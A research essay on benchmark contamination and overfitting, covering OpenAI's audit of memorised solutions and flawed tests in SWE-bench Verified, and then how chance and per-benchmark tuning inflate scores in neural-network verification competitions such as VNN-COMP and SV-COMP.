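SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems, each taken from a bug report or feature request in a public software project. A language model has to change the code, and automatic tests check the result. The original solutions are also public, so they may be in a model's training data.

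OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit from that February in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 was given the solutions and had up to 15 attempts to get a model to reproduce memorized material, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce solutions or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. In one case, a model reproduced the four lines a developer had changed, along with the comment above them.

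OpenAI also gives an example of how such knowledge can raise a score. One problem's tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 drew on a later version's release notes in its training data, in which the developers reported adding the parameter. A programmer with only the description could have written a correct solution and still failed the tests.

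The benchmark contained many such unfair tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others checked for features missing from the problem description. If no model could pass these 82 without prior knowledge, solving all of the other 418 would give a score of only 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains could easily come from memorization rather than skill.

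The audit shows that the models were trained on some of the problems, but it does not measure how many points this added to each score. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it sells competing models. However, its own model was among those that had memorised solutions, and Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

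OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, since its method had found fewer and less serious cases there. Within eight months, the best scores on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI later audited it too. Models were improving quickly, so the rise does not prove that they had seen the answers, but it shows how soon a new public benchmark can lose much of its ability to distinguish the best systems. Replacing one fixed set of problems with another therefore gives only temporary protection, and developers need a regular supply of new problems.

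### How far these findings apply to verifiers

The results for image classifiers are only weak reassurance for verification because verification benchmarks are much smaller. With ImageNet's 50,000 images, the standard error of a 60% solve rate would be only about 0.2 percentage points, so luck hardly matters. With 100 verification instances, it is 4.9 points, and luck can decide the ranking.

Tuning each benchmark separately makes the problem worse. The 2026 main track of VNN-COMP had 3,373 instances. Suppose a developer tries 50 equally good, independent configurations, each with a true solve rate of 60%, and chooses the one that scores best across all these instances. By the earlier calculation, its measured rate is too high by about 1.9 points on average. If the developer instead uses the same test results to choose the best configuration separately for each of 24 benchmarks, with about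 140 instances each, the average error rises to about 9.3 points.

Adopting SV-COMP's rule of one parameter set would therefore remove about four-fifths of this kind of luck from VNN-COMP. The real amounts would be smaller because a tool's configurations are not independent. The rule would also disadvantage tools that cannot choose a suitable solving mode automatically.

Large public collections are less vulnerable to chance. For 36,402 tasks, the same calculation gives an inflation of only 0.6 points, which partly explains why SV-COMP can publish its tasks in advance. But the figure assumes that the tasks are independent, and it applies only to the whole collection, while some categories are much smaller. Sizes varied even more in SMT-COMP 2018, for which Weber and colleagues list one group with a single instance and another with 72,705.

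A fall in performance on new instances is easier to interpret in verification than in image classification, because an instance generator can repeat the original procedure exactly. Recht and colleagues had to imitate a collection process that involved human judgement, and even a careful imitation gave harder images. Verification researchers could compare gains on known and new instances, as Recht and colleagues did. In the earlier example, tuning added 10 points on the known instances and 6 on the new ones, so each point gained on the known instances corresponded to 0.6 points on the new ones. For image classifiers, the corresponding figure was above 1.

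Training data could become a problem for verifiers too, although most of them do not learn from text. Developers increasingly use coding assistants, as Vibecheck's did, and an assistant may have been trained on public competition repositories that contain settings for particular benchmarks. It could suggest those settings for a new tool without the developer knowing where they came from. Testing the tool on the same networks with new photographs would not reveal this.

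VNN-COMP could obtain unfamiliar networks by adapting the SAT Competition's rule. If each of the 13 tools in 2026 had come with 20 new instances, the organisers would have had 260, equal to about 8% of the main track. New photographs for an old classifier should not count as new instances, so teams would have to train or find new networks. That is more work than writing new formulas and may discourage small teams. The organisers could reduce the work by asking each team for only two or three networks and generating the properties themselves after the deadline.
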